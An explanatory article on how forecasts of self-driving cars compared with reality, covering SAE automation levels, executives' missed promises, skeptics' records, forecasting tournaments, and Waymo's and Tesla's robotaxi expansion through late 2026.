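# Self-driving car timelines and the overestimation of AI

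## What counts as a self-driving car

A self-driving car's software does all the driving, so nobody inside has to watch the road or stand ready to take the wheel. Engineers have worked on such cars since the 1980s, and in the 2010s the leaders of several car and technology companies promised them within a few years. The cars arrived later than promised and were more limited. By December 2026, people in a growing number of cities could ride in a robotaxi, a taxi with no human driver in the car, but nobody could buy a car that would drive itself wherever its owner liked.

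Early hopes for self-driving cars rested on demonstrations. In 1986 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University filled a van with cameras and computers and had it steer itself at low speed. In 2004 DARPA, the research agency of the US military, offered a million dollars to the team whose driverless vehicle could cross about 140 miles of the Mojave Desert fastest, but no vehicle got past the eighth mile. Five vehicles finished a similar course the next year, and in 2007 six finished a race through mock city streets among other moving cars. Google hired engineers from those races for a project it began in 2009, which later became the company Waymo. The progress between 2004 and 2007 made it easy to believe that the remaining work would take only a few more years.

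Here, overestimating a capability means expecting it earlier than it arrives. Someone who expected robotaxis in 2018 and first saw one in 2024 overestimated the technology, even though it did come. People make the same complaint about other kinds of AI. Andrej Karpathy, who once led the team behind the carmaker Tesla's driving software, told Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that he saw "some over-prediction going on in the industry" about AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. He guessed that useful agents were about a decade off, though they could arrive sooner. The driverless-car forecasts may have failed for reasons typical of AI, in which case people should expect other AI products to run late too, or for reasons peculiar to driving.

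### Who has to watch the road

Much of the confusion about dates comes from mixing up driver assistance and self-driving cars. Driver assistance is software that steers and brakes while a person in the car stays responsible and must watch the road. A self-driving car, in the strict sense, has no person in that role. The two can look alike from the street. TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026) describes a ride with Rohullah Hashimi, an Uber driver in San Francisco, whose Tesla Model Y drove itself through neighborhood streets, past a construction zone, up the hill of Twin Peaks and into a parking space. Hashimi estimated that the software does about 95% of his driving. Legally, he is still the driver the whole time and may not text at the wheel.

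The products differ in who has to catch the mistakes. Software that makes one dangerous error in a thousand miles can be pleasant to use with an attentive person behind the wheel, but unsafe without one.

The usual way of sorting these systems is a scale from 0 to 5, set out in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). SAE is an engineering society that writes standards for the vehicle industry. At level 0 the person does all the driving, and at level 1 the software handles either the steering or the speed. The levels that matter most for the forecasts are these:

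- **Level 2.** The software steers and controls speed at the same time, and a person supervises it throughout. Hashimi's Model Y is an example.
- **Level 4.** The software does all the driving within set limits. If something breaks, or the car is about to leave those limits, the software brings it to a safe stop without anyone's help. A Waymo taxi works this way, and its passenger can sleep.
- **Level 5.** The software can drive anywhere, and in any conditions, that a typically skilled person could manage. An owner could send the car to the airport to fetch the family while staying at home.

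Level 3 is a borderline case because the software does all the driving in some situations, such as a freeway traffic jam, but a person must take over when alerted. No company claimed to have reached level 5 at the start of 2026, according to *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), a yearly review in which the roboticist Rodney Brooks grades forecasts he made in 2018.

The scale is poorly suited to judging whether forecasts came true, partly because a level describes a function of the car, not the whole car. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* explains that levels apply to functions because a function may be switched off or unavailable on a given road. One car can therefore offer level 2 on the highway and level 4 in a parking garage.

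Nobody measures a system's level of automation. SAE International holds that no complete test for it is possible, so the manufacturer assigns the level according to what it designed the system to do. A prototype designed for level 4 counts as level 4 even while an employee sits at the wheel to correct it, and a system designed for level 5 keeps that label even after it encounters a road it cannot handle. A company could therefore have technically met a promise of "level 4 by 2020" with a test car that nobody would have trusted to drive unsupervised.

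### Where the software may drive, and who helps it

A level means little unless we also know the streets, weather and hours to which the maker confines the system, which engineers call its operational design domain. This domain can be tiny, as in one of SAE's examples, a vehicle that never leaves a military base, runs only in daylight and stays under 25 miles per hour. Makers can also expand it in steps. Waymo, for example, set out to add nearly 250 square miles within a week across Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the San Francisco Bay Area (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

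The size and difficulty of the operating area are often a better guide to a system's ability than its level. Airport shuttles on closed tracks have driven themselves at level 4 for decades, because barriers keep everything else out of their way. SAE International says that a level 3 system on open roads, in mixed traffic and bad weather, faces a much harder technical task. A company may also keep its cars out of a district for reasons other than the software's limits, such as too little expected revenue or too much risk. A map of the service does not show which reason applied.

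During testing, and often in the first months of a service, a company puts a safety driver in the car, an employee who can take over. Engineers call it a disengagement when this person takes over or the software gives up control. For years, California required companies that tested on its roads to report disengagements, and the number of miles between them became a public measure of progress, though a very rough one. A nervous safety driver takes over when there is no need, a company that tests on quiet suburban streets will look better than one that tests downtown, and SAE's document offers no common definition of a disengagement.

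Cars without a safety driver may still get help from people elsewhere. In remote assistance, a person answers a request from the car or suggests a path, but does not steer it in real time. For example, if a robotaxi stops in front of an object that seems too big to drive over, a remote assistant can look through the car's cameras, see that the object is an empty bag, and tell the system to go on. If the assistant worked the steering and brakes, that would be remote driving, which SAE International does not count as automation.

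A power cut that knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco on December 20, 2025 showed how much a service can depend on such help. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a person to confirm first. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and the waiting cars added to the traffic jams.

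Brooks concludes from episodes like this that robotaxis fall somewhat short of what level 4 promises. But SAE's definitions allow remote assistance at level 4. Both of SAE's examples of it involve level 4 vehicles, since the software keeps driving throughout. A system would drop to level 3 only if it relied on a remote person to take over the driving when it failed. Brooks has a better case on cost. Assistants have to be paid, so a fleet that calls them often loses part of what it saves by having no drivers. He reports a belief that the calls come every few miles, but the companies do not advertise the figure.

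### One car, several verdicts

SAE advises engineers to avoid the term "self-driving" because people use it for at least three situations: no driver is present, a person is present but does none of the driving, or the software does any part of the driving. Hashimi's trip up Twin Peaks counts as self-driving only in the last sense, because he was responsible for watching for hazards, which is part of driving.

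Tesla sells this software in the United States as "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". In Europe, the company has renamed it "Tesla Assisted Driving" but changed little else about the product. It did so after Germany's transport ministry called the old name misleading because the driver must pay attention at all times (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*).

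Tesla also uses the Model Y in its own taxi fleet, so the same model could be driver assistance when privately owned, a robotaxi in Austin, Texas, and a taxi with a safety driver in the San Francisco Bay Area. Reports of Model Ys driving around Austin with nobody on board to supervise them began in December 2025, though paying customers still rode with a Tesla employee then. By August 2026 the Austin fleet appeared to be running without supervision, according to *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026). Two months later, every Tesla taxi in the Bay Area still had a safety driver. *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* (Lambert, 2026) attributes this to California's demand for data from any company that operates above level 2, which Tesla does not want to release.

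### Scoring a forecast of "full autonomy"

A forecast of "full autonomy by 2020" can likewise come out badly wrong or nearly right, depending on the yardstick.

The strictest standard is a level 5 car that a private person can own. By this standard, every forecast with a date up to 2026 failed. But a driverless car that people can buy need not be level 5. In November 2026 Tesla put the Cybercab, a car without a steering wheel, on sale for $29,990, with deliveries planned for December (Klender, 2026, *Tesla Cybercab goes on sale for $29,990, slated for December deliveries*). Dow (2026) objected in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel* that buyers would not be able to use it at all. Tesla aimed to let customers' cars drive without supervision in the second quarter of 2027, and then only where its taxi service already ran. A private car with that restriction would be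 level 4, so it would fulfil a forecast of a driverless car that people can buy, but not a forecast of one that can go anywhere.

The most lenient test is a level 4 taxi service in part of one city, and by that test the forecasters were off by only a few years. But people disagree about whether existing services pass it. In 2018 Brooks predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even within a restricted area. By January 2025 he conceded that Waymo's service in San Francisco looked and felt like one, but he withheld full credit because humans assist the cars remotely. Brooks is widely considered a pessimist, and if remote assistance is allowed, this prediction was too pessimistic by years.

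A level 4 taxi service in many cities falls between these definitions, and the forecaster has to say how many cities. In his 2018 list, Brooks predicted such a service in ten major US cities no earlier than 2025, and in 50 of the 100 biggest no earlier than 2028. This definition comes closest to measuring whether the technology has changed how people travel. But a company also needs permits, vehicles and a great deal of money to open in a new city, so a slow spread could reflect a shortage of any of these and not only the limits of the software.

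The fairest way to judge a vague forecast is by what its audience would have understood at the time. Brooks recalls that people first took "self-driving car" to mean a family car that took its owners wherever they told it to go, and only later a taxi. A mid-2010s promise about cars in general should therefore be judged by the stricter family-car standard, while a promise of a taxi service in a chosen city should be judged only by whether that service exists.

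## Who predicted driverless cars by 2021, and who doubted it

Between 2012 and 2019, leaders of at least seven car and technology companies gave dates for driverless cars, mostly between 2017 and 2021. Hardly any of these promises came true in the sense their audience would have understood. Carmakers, consultants, academics and some 1,600 people in a forecasting tournament also put dates or odds on driverless cars in those years. Many of them were more doubtful than the company leaders, whose promises people still cite as proof that everyone expected too much. Some of the doubters later expected too little.

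### What the companies promised

Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, made one of the earliest promises in September 2012, when California's governor visited the company to sign a law on testing self-driving cars. The Mountain View Voice (2012) reported Brin saying that one could "count on one hand" the years before people could experience the technology. He expected many Google employees to try the cars within a year and the public to follow several years later. In 2017 Waymo invited families around Phoenix, Arizona, to ride in its cars, but with an employee on board. Brin's loose wording covered those rides, though few of his listeners would have called them driverless.

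Chris Urmson, who ran Google's project, gave his date as a goal. When someone asked him in October 2015 when people could buy a driverless car, he said he had a 12-year-old son and wanted him never to need a driver's license. Californians can get one at 16, so Fortune (2015) took the answer to mean about four years.

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, made the most promises and the boldest ones. In December 2015 he expected "complete autonomy in approximately two years". Korosec (2015), in *Elon Musk Says Tesla Vehicles Will Drive Themselves in Two Years*, described the goal as a car that could drive on any road in any condition, which would be level 5 on SAE's scale. Fourteen months earlier, Musk had given 2023 as the year when a driver could fall asleep and wake up at the destination, the most cautious and least inaccurate date he gave for such a car. From 2016 on, he usually promised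 it within one or two years, and he kept postponing the date as the years passed.

In October 2016 Musk also promised a demonstration drive from a home in Los Angeles to Times Square in New York. According to Inverse, he felt "pretty good" about a Tesla doing this by the end of 2017 without anyone touching the controls or even the charging cable. This was a much smaller promise than a finished product, because one car had to complete one trip, on a route Tesla could choose and rehearse. Tesla missed that deadline too, and had still not made the drive by May 2019.

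Musk made his best-known forecast at an investor event in April 2019, where he said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. He was counting cars that customers owned or would soon buy. Fortune (2019) reported his claim that every Tesla then in production had the necessary hardware, so all of them could become self-driving through a software update, which Tesla still had to finish.

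According to Inverse's *Tesla Autonomy Day*, Musk expected the cars to drive themselves to Tesla's own satisfaction by the second quarter of 2020. Tesla would then have to convince regulators, and he expected approval in at least some places that year. But in January 2021 he was still predicting that the cars would become more reliable than a human driver by the end of the year, so the software was late before any regulator had to rule on it.

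Carmakers made similar promises. Carlos Ghosn, then head of Nissan, said in 2013 that the company would have self-driving cars ready for sale by 2020. In 2015, Wang Jin of the Chinese internet company Baidu also gave 2020 as the date, according to a 2021 review of such forecasts by Gizmodo Australia. In August 2016, Ford's chief executive, Mark Fields, promised a car with no steering wheel or pedals within five years. Ride-hailing services would use it first, and consumers would be able to buy it later, according to Durbin (2016), in *Ford says it will have a fully autonomous car by 2021*. Ford's press release, reprinted by Electrek (2016), was more exact than most because it specified level 4 and "high-volume" production. General Motors (GM) announced in January 2018 that its subsidiary Cruise would put a car without a steering wheel into service in 2019.

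The ride-hailing company Lyft made perhaps the most ambitious promise after Musk's. In *Lyft Co-Founder*, a September 2016 essay, its co-founder John Zimmer forecast that self-driving cars would provide most of Lyft's rides across the country within five years. He also expected private car ownership to all but end in major US cities by 2025. Lyft repeated the five-year promise in a slide presentation introducing its self-driving unit, Level 5.

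| Speaker | Made in | Claim | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google | 2012 | People can experience self-driving cars | 2017 | Invited families rode in test cars with an employee on board |
| Carlos Ghosn, Nissan | 2013 | Self-driving cars ready for sale | 2020 | No such car on sale |
| Wang Jin, Baidu | 2015 | Driverless cars on sale to Chinese consumers | 2020 | No such car on sale; limited level 4 testing by 2021 |
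| Chris Urmson, Google | 2015 | Self-driving car available to buy (a goal) | 2019 | No such car on sale |
| Elon Musk, Tesla | 2015 | Complete autonomy | 2017 | Owners still had to supervise the software in 2026 |
| Elon Musk, Tesla | 2016 | One drive from Los Angeles to New York without human help | 2017 | No such drive by the deadline |
| Mark Fields, Ford | 2016 | High-volume level 4 car without steering wheel or pedals | 2021 | Ford stopped funding its self-driving partner in 2022 |
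| John Zimmer, Lyft | 2016 | Most Lyft rides in self-driving cars | 2021 | Lyft sold its self-driving unit in 2021 |
| General Motors | 2018 | Car without a steering wheel in service | 2019 | No such service; GM disbanded Cruise in 2024 |
| Elon Musk, Tesla | 2019 | More than a million robotaxis | 2020 | None; Tesla's taxi service opened in June 2025 with an employee in each car |

Ford did not keep its promise, but the promise was a fair forecast of the technology. Ford never ran a taxi without a steering wheel, and in October 2022 it and Volkswagen stopped funding Argo AI, the company developing their self-driving software. By the end of 2025, however, Amazon's subsidiary Zoox was carrying passengers in Las Vegas in a vehicle with no steering wheel, about four years later than Ford had forecast and in small numbers. Zimmer's forecast looks worse, because even in 2026 no large ride-hailing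 company provided most of its rides without drivers.

Brooks keeps a longer list of 20 dated predictions by major executives, most of them from around 2017, and has marked the ones that the executives later withdrew. Eighteen had fallen due by the end of 2025. Brooks reported in January 2026 that none had come true, either on time or later. The missed deadlines are hard to dispute. His finding that none came true later rests on a stricter standard, because he does not accept a taxi service that relies on remote assistance as what the executives promised.

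Musk kept making such forecasts after Tesla's service opened. In July 2025 he thought it would probably reach half the US population by the end of the year, and in January 2026 he expected it to be in dozens of major cities by the end of 2026. By late November Tesla was running cars without an employee on board in eight metropolitan areas. He was more accurate about specific, near-term events. In 2014 he said that Teslas would handle most highway driving the next year, and Tesla released its highway driver assistance in October 2015. In June 2025 he announced that a car would drive itself from the factory to a customer's home by the end of the month, and it did.

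### Why loud promises are a poor sample

A list of famous failed forecasts is a poor guide to how often people in the industry were wrong, because modest forecasts rarely become famous. Honda said in 2017 that it would sell a level 3 car by 2020, and the car went on sale in Japan in March 2021. Gizmodo Australia's reviewer congratulated the company on being only three months late. Hardly anyone cites this forecast now, and a company that declined to give a date cannot appear on such a list.

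The people who made the promises also had a financial interest in them. At the 2019 event, Musk called it "financially insane" to buy any car but a Tesla, because a Tesla would soon be able to earn money as a taxi. Tesla was already selling its unfinished self-driving software as an option, which cost $15,000 by early 2023. Brooks thinks the prospect of taxi income persuaded many buyers to pay for it. Lyft did not sell cars, but it would have been far more valuable without drivers to pay.

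Some investors doubted the promises at the time. Tesla's shares fell 3.9% around the 2019 event, which Fortune attributed to investors' skepticism, though share prices can move for many reasons. Investors later sued, accusing Musk of fraud over his timelines. In September 2024 a US judge dismissed the case but left the investors free to file again. The judge accepted Tesla's argument that the statements were "corporate puffery", optimism too vague for an investor to rely on.

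Still, some of the promises were probably sincere. On the day of its announcement, Ford said it would double its staff in Silicon Valley and put $75 million into Velodyne, which makes lidar sensors that measure distance with laser light. Companies seldom spend that much on a forecast they think is false. Musk admitted in a July 2021 post, quoted by Vice, that he "didn't expect it to be so hard". He may have been sincere each time, but because he named another date after every miss, his later forecasts are much weaker evidence of what informed people believed.

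### Whether the wider field agreed

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argues that most experts never shared the optimism. In early 2016 he bet at even odds that self-driving ride services would be available in ten US cities by July 2023. He later made about a dozen similar bets, because nearly everyone he spoke to disagreed with him. He put the probability at 60% in April 2016, between 50% and 60% in mid-2017, and below 50% by 2018.

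He lost the bets. In July 2023 only Phoenix clearly met his terms, and San Francisco was close. He recalled that people in technology companies, universities and the self-driving industry had mostly thought 50% was too high. Three people who worked on self-driving cars told him the estimate seemed crazy. He had spent only 10 to 20 hours studying the field, and he concluded that he should have given more weight to experts who knew of obstacles they could not easily explain.

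Christiano also thought that 60% had been too high but not absurd. He said that on the evidence of 2016 he should have given 30% to 40%, and that 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%. Arithmetic supports his view that the lost bets are weaker evidence than they seem. Someone who says 60% gives a 40% chance to the event not happening, while a skeptic who says 10% gives that a 90% chance. If the event doesn't happen, the result favors the skeptic by 90 to 40, so a listener who had trusted both equally should now put about 69% on the skeptic having the better estimate. Having a dozen bets adds nothing to this, because they were all about nearly the same event. A person who says "for sure", as Musk did about the million robotaxis, gives almost no chance to what happened and should lose far more credibility.

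Christiano based his account of what experts thought on his own conversations, which he described seven years later, but reports from the time support much of it. Fortune noted in October 2015 that most car executives expected a commercial self-driving car to be at least a decade away. Two months later, Leftlane News' *Musk* contrasted Tesla's two-year forecast with the consensus among established carmakers of 2025 to 2030. The Christian Science Monitor's *Lyft president says car ownership will 'all but end' by 2025* called Zimmer's timeline much more ambitious than the carmakers'.

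The consulting firm McKinsey came closest to predicting what happened. In a 2017 report that Gizmodo Australia quoted at length, it expected level 4 vehicles to appear within five years, but only for particular uses in particular areas. It warned that proving the cars safe might take years because they would first have to encounter many uncommon situations. This sober forecast was available when the promises were at their height, before the delays.

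Other evidence counts against Christiano. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who worked on automated driving, said in 2016 that Zimmer's timeline matched his own and those of many others, according to Stanford CIS's *Lyft sees robot taxis approaching fast*. He expected most people to use self-driving cars as a service instead of buying one, so the technology could spread faster than earlier improvements that had to wait for drivers to replace their cars. Anyone who believed that most Lyft rides would be driverless by 2021 must have thought ten cities by 2023 nearly certain, and so was far more optimistic than Christiano.

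Optimism was also common outside the companies and universities. According to Gizmodo Australia, Business Insider predicted in 2016 that 10 million self-driving cars would be in use by 2020, although its figure included cars that still needed a driver some of the time. Safe Home Alabama's *Why 95 Percent of Your Driving Won’t Be in Your Own Car* reported a 2017 forecast by the think tank RethinkX that shared, self-driving electric vehicles would account for 95% of the miles traveled in the United States by 2030.

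Investment in self-driving technology is ambiguous evidence that investors were optimistic about it. By one estimate, venture capitalists had put in more than $100 billion by 2021. Christiano points out that a modest chance of success can justify a large investment. If the business would be worth a trillion dollars, for example, a 10% chance of success is worth $100 billion. Investors could therefore have spent this much while thinking failure was much more likely.

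The field was divided, and the established carmakers were generally more cautious. Executives who thought in 2015 that any commercial service was more than a decade away were slightly too pessimistic, since Waymo was selling rides without a driver in three cities by January 2025. But 2025 was too early a forecast for cars that consumers could buy and use without supervision. The skeptics Christiano met were right to doubt 2023, and they didn't need to know the correct date to do so.

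### Forecasts with numbers attached

Most forecasts from these years are difficult to score because few people gave probabilities. One exception is a tournament that ran from July 2017 to August 2018, in which participants gave percentages and could revise them as news came in. Good Judgment, a company that builds on the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research into forecasting, ran the tournament with researchers at the Wharton School. *Good Judgment “Disruptions from Vehicle Innovations” Challenge*, by Kapoor, MacDuffie and Wilde, reports that nearly 1,600 people made almost 12,000 forecasts on 17 questions about the car industry, eight of which concerned self-driving.

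The crowd at first favored the answer that would have meant progress on six of the eight self-driving questions, but it grew pessimistic on five of those six before they closed. Three of the eight ended with the more favorable answer, but one of these was only about whether Uber would settle a lawsuit with Waymo or lose it, and another was about the number of copies of Baidu's software on a programmers' website. The other five ended with the less favorable answer. For example, Audi failed to sell or lease a car with its planned traffic-jam system by July 2018, and no manufacturer held a permit for driverless testing in California that month.

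Forecasters placed a lot of trust in company announcements, as one tournament question shows. GM's Cruise unit had said it would test its cars in New York City, and in November 2017 the tournament asked whether GM would do so before April 2018. Even a single test with a safety driver would have counted. The crowd put the chance at 70% until the end of the year, then cut it to about 35% in early January as forecasters decided that GM was too busy with its tests in California. In March an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, and the estimate fell to zero by the deadline. GM did not run the New York test in time.

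The crowd was too pessimistic on another question, whether Waymo would open a driverless service to the public before July 2018. Its probability estimate started at about 75% in November 2017, fell below half in December and settled at 15% in the new year. Forecasters worried about legal liability and public mistrust. In March 2018 the organizers ruled that the answer was yes.

That ruling depended on generous terms. Rides for people Waymo had picked for its early rider program counted as a service open to the public, and an employee could be in the car but not in the driver's seat. More than a year later, Brooks wrote in *AGI Has Been Delayed* that every self-driving trial on public roads still had a safety employee on board and that only 400 approved people could use Waymo's Phoenix trial. Under a stricter definition, the crowd's 15% would have been a good forecast. The questions also all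 closed within a year, so they are weak evidence of what the participants expected for 2021.

Forecasters on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, gave later dates. Metaculus (2020) asked when self-driving taxis would be available to those users. In January 2025 the median answer was December 2026. The middle half of the distribution ran from July 2025 to the end of 2028, and about 7% of it lay beyond 2034, while company leaders were still naming single years. Waymo was already operating in three cities by then, so the spread reflects doubt about how soon taxis would reach these users as well as doubt about the technology.

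### How the doubters did

Among the doubters, Brooks has the longest public record. In the spring of 2019 he correctly predicted that Tesla would have zero robotaxis on the road on December 31, 2020, rather than the projected million. He counted a car only if it had no safety driver, took paying members of the public to destinations they chose, and drove on ordinary streets among human drivers. The investor Kai-Fu Lee, who is much more enthusiastic about AI than Brooks, agreed with him and offered to eat the million cars if they appeared.

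Brooks's forecasts of January 2018 are harder to score, because most have the form "no earlier than". Such a forecast fails only if the event comes too soon, so it counts as correct even if the event comes decades later or never. His date of 2025 for taxi services in ten cities held, since Waymo was in only five at the start of 2026, and his date of 2028 for 50 cities was still safe in December 2026. But we can't tell from either result whether he expected the services soon after those dates or much later.

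His worst forecast was that a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off would not be possible before 2032. In January 2025 he conceded that Waymo's San Francisco service resembled one. He marked the forecast with a new category, "hemming and hawing", rather than as simply too pessimistic. The category is for achievements that seem to match a forecast but in his view rely on people working out of sight.

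This leaves Brooks open to the complaint that he changes his criteria. The three conditions he set in 2019 ruled out a safety driver but did not cover remote assistance, and Waymo's service meets all three. His other objection, that Waymo chooses where to pick him up and seldom drops him right at his house, is stronger, because his 2018 list did specify arbitrary stops and compared them with what Uber and ordinary taxis already offered. Even so, a service that leaves a passenger a short walk from home is much closer to what he thought impossible before 2032 than to the service with fixed, marked stops that he expected first. Judged as the executives were in section 1, by what an ordinary listener would have understood, he was about eight years too pessimistic.

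Brooks also relied too heavily on one remark by Urmson. In 2019 he quoted Urmson as saying that driverless cars would join the roads "over the next 30 to 50 years", and took this as proof that even a leader of the field thought the problem was very hard. Readers replied with other interviews in which Urmson expected small services within five years, followed by a long period of growth. Urmson had also spoken of tens of thousands of vehicles. Brooks answered that the early services would not be level 5 and that tens of thousands of cars without safety drivers would not appear by 2021. Brooks was right on both points, but small services did arrive within five years, as Urmson had said.

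Brooks showed the same tendency when he wrote about Tesla in January 2026. He judged that Tesla was "not on a path to becoming a real service" and that only Waymo and Zoox mattered in the United States. He wrote that any realistic use of the Cybercab was years away and that he would not be surprised if it never came. Eight months later, on September 3, Tesla began carrying paying passengers in Cybercabs in Austin. Most of Tesla's operating areas were small, and its service could still fail as a business, but Brooks was wrong that the Cybercab was years away.

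Some skeptics misjudged which problem the companies had to solve. Human Transit's *Are Fully Driverless Vehicles Coming Soon?* argued that driverless taxis would require level 5, and doubted whether anyone could reach that level from cars that still needed an attentive person. Waymo avoided this problem by running level 4 cars within a limited area. The essay's more modest claim, that nobody knew whether driverless cars would soon be cheap and plentiful, has held up better.

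By 2021, expectations had fallen. Vice reported that some researchers now thought fully self-driving cars could be decades away, and Business Insider, which had once predicted 10 million of them by 2020, had also begun to give timelines in decades. Argo AI's closure in 2022 seemed to support this pessimism. That year Zimmer, who had promised a mostly driverless Lyft by 2021, said the technology would not replace drivers for at least another decade.

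Many expert judgments from this period were narrower than the verdict people often remember, that self-driving was dead. A 2023 article in The Conversation called the driverless revolution "overhyped" and said companies had badly underestimated the difficulty. It also predicted that development would continue, with taxi services and heavy vehicles making the best progress and sales to the public coming later. That order has held up so far. Zimmer's new forecast also still held in 2026, since human drivers had not disappeared from ride-hailing. The mistake was to assume that a useful taxi service must be far off because a car that could go anywhere was decades away.

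Christiano avoided this mistake. In July 2023, just after losing his bets, he gave a median of about two and a half years, or around January 2026, for when people could hail a self-driving car in ten of the 50 largest US cities. His median was about three and a half years if the service also had to cover more than half of the trips within each city. He had changed both numbers within a minute of posting them, and told readers to take that as a sign of how unsure he was.

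Waymo served five cities at the start of 2026. In October Sundar Pichai, who heads its parent company Alphabet, said it served 15 major US cities. The tenth therefore opened at most about nine months after Christiano's median date. A few of the 15 may not be on his list of the 50 largest, but this would change the result by months at most. Christiano had also told a reader that he would repeat his old bet at even odds with a deadline of July 2028. He would have won about two years before that deadline.

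## How far driverless services had spread by December 2026

At the start of December 2026, Waymo ran driverless taxis in about 15 US cities and gave more than half a million rides a week. Tesla had smaller services in eight cities, and Baidu and its rivals ran large ones in China. Every service operated within a limited area, and together they accounted for a tiny share of the world's driving. The cars still needed occasional human help, which critics such as Brooks take as a sign that the companies have not delivered the autonomy they promised.

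### From Phoenix to 15 cities

Waymo began selling rides in the suburbs of Phoenix in December 2018, but nearly all of its first customers rode with a safety driver at the wheel. In October 2020 it opened a driverless service to the public in part of the Phoenix area. It opened to the public in San Francisco in June 2024 and in a third city, Los Angeles, that November, almost six years after the first paid rides.

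Waymo added its next cities much faster. In 2025 it expanded to Austin and Atlanta, where passengers book its cars through Uber's app. Pichai (2026) told investors on the April *Q1 2026 earnings call* that Waymo had opened in six more cities since January, most recently Nashville, and now served 11. On September 1 it began taking riders in Denver, San Diego and Tampa.

Reports disagree about the total at that point. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) gives 13 metropolitan areas but reprints a Bloomberg list of 14. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) also gives 14, which is correct because April's 11 plus the three new cities makes 14. Waymo's website showed 15 by the end of October, according to *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026). The fifteenth may be San José, which Herger counts separately from San Francisco.

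Waymo opens a city in stages. It first maps the streets and tests its cars with specialist drivers at the wheel, as AFP's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026) described for its first German city. It then invites people from a waiting list, and later opens the service to everyone. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) announced on October 14 that San Diego and Tampa had opened to anyone with the app six weeks after their first invited riders. Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive, said that some cities take only a few months from mapping to paid rides, while others take much longer, especially where a city or state has no rules for robotaxis. Much of what Waymo learned in its first three cities evidently carried over to the others.

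The fleet grew as well, from about 1,500 cars in May 2025 to 4,000 in October 2026. Waymo planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). The cars were spread unevenly among the cities. In September the San Francisco region had more than 1,200 and Los Angeles more than 900, together over half the fleet. San Antonio, Denver, San Diego and Tampa had dozens each.

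Waymo's cars had driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver by August 2026. Fraga (2026) reported in *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara* that the total had passed 300 million by late October. According to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026), the company was adding about 50 million miles a quarter.

### The target of a million rides a week

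Waymo publishes its weekly ride count only occasionally. The table combines Waymo's figures, some of them collected by the forecasting company FutureSearch, with estimates for early 2025 and December 2025 from Sacra, which researches private companies.

| Date | US cities | Rides a week |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 3 | About 200,000 |
| April 2025 | 4 | 250,000 |
| December 2025 | 5 | About 450,000 |
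| April 2026 | 11 | More than 500,000 |
| November 2026 | 15 | More than 500,000 |

In December 2025, Waymo wrote in its *2025 year in review* (2025) that it was on a path to a million rides every week by the end of 2026. Mawakana was firmer in a February interview quoted in Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026), saying that Waymo would pass a million paid US rides a week by the end of the year.

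Alphabet's later statements do not show it reaching the target. In April Pichai said that weekly rides had passed 500,000 and doubled in less than a year. In the *Q2 2026 earnings call* in July, Pichai (2026) said that Waymo had introduced a new vehicle, the Ojai, but he gave no weekly figure and did not mention the target. Alphabet gave no figure in October either. On November 17 a Waymo spokesperson still put the number at "over half a million", a level the company had reached in March.

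Robotaxi companies must report their rides to California's Public Utilities Commission, so the state's records allow an independent check. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week, in its busiest month there so far. If California's share of Waymo's rides matched its share of the fleet, which is a little over half, Waymo was giving about 630,000 rides a week nationwide. The estimate falls to about 540,000 if California's share of rides instead matched its share of miles, which was 33.3 million of the roughly 50 million that Waymo drove in a quarter.

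Herger's estimate of about 4 million rides a month, or more than 900,000 a week, is too high. He assumed that the San Francisco Bay Area alone had 1.4 million rides a month and about a third of the cars. Hubbard's figures imply that 1.4 million was roughly the monthly total for all of California in the spring.

With less than four weeks of the year left, Waymo was therefore almost certain to miss its target. Waymo had made this forecast a year ahead, about a service it already ran and had the best data on, and the forecast was still far too high. Waymo tripled its number of cities in 2026, but its weekly rides grew by only about 20% to 40%.

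Waymo stopped using freeways for more than two months, which may explain part of the shortfall. It resumed at the end of July. Its California rides averaged about 288,000 a week in July and August, down from 315,000 in June, then jumped in September. The September figure was 50% higher than a year earlier, but only 8% higher than the best weekly rate in April.

In the third quarter, Waymo's cars drove 47.9% of their California miles without a rider, up from 41.1% in the second. Some empty driving is normal, since human taxi drivers also cruise without passengers. Hubbard suggests that the increase could come from a fleet growing faster than demand, from cars preparing for new districts, or from a poor distribution of cars while freeway service was returning. The state's data cannot separate these explanations. Waymo's California miles rose 18% that quarter while its rides fell 3%, so miles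 driven are an unreliable measure of how many people use the service.

### Tesla, Zoox and the Chinese services

Tesla opened its service in Austin in June 2025 with 10 to 12 Model Ys. An employee rode in the front passenger seat of each car and occasionally had to move to the driver's seat. In early 2026 Tesla began sending out some cars with no employee on board. InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year* reported that spring that only a limited number of cars were running this way.

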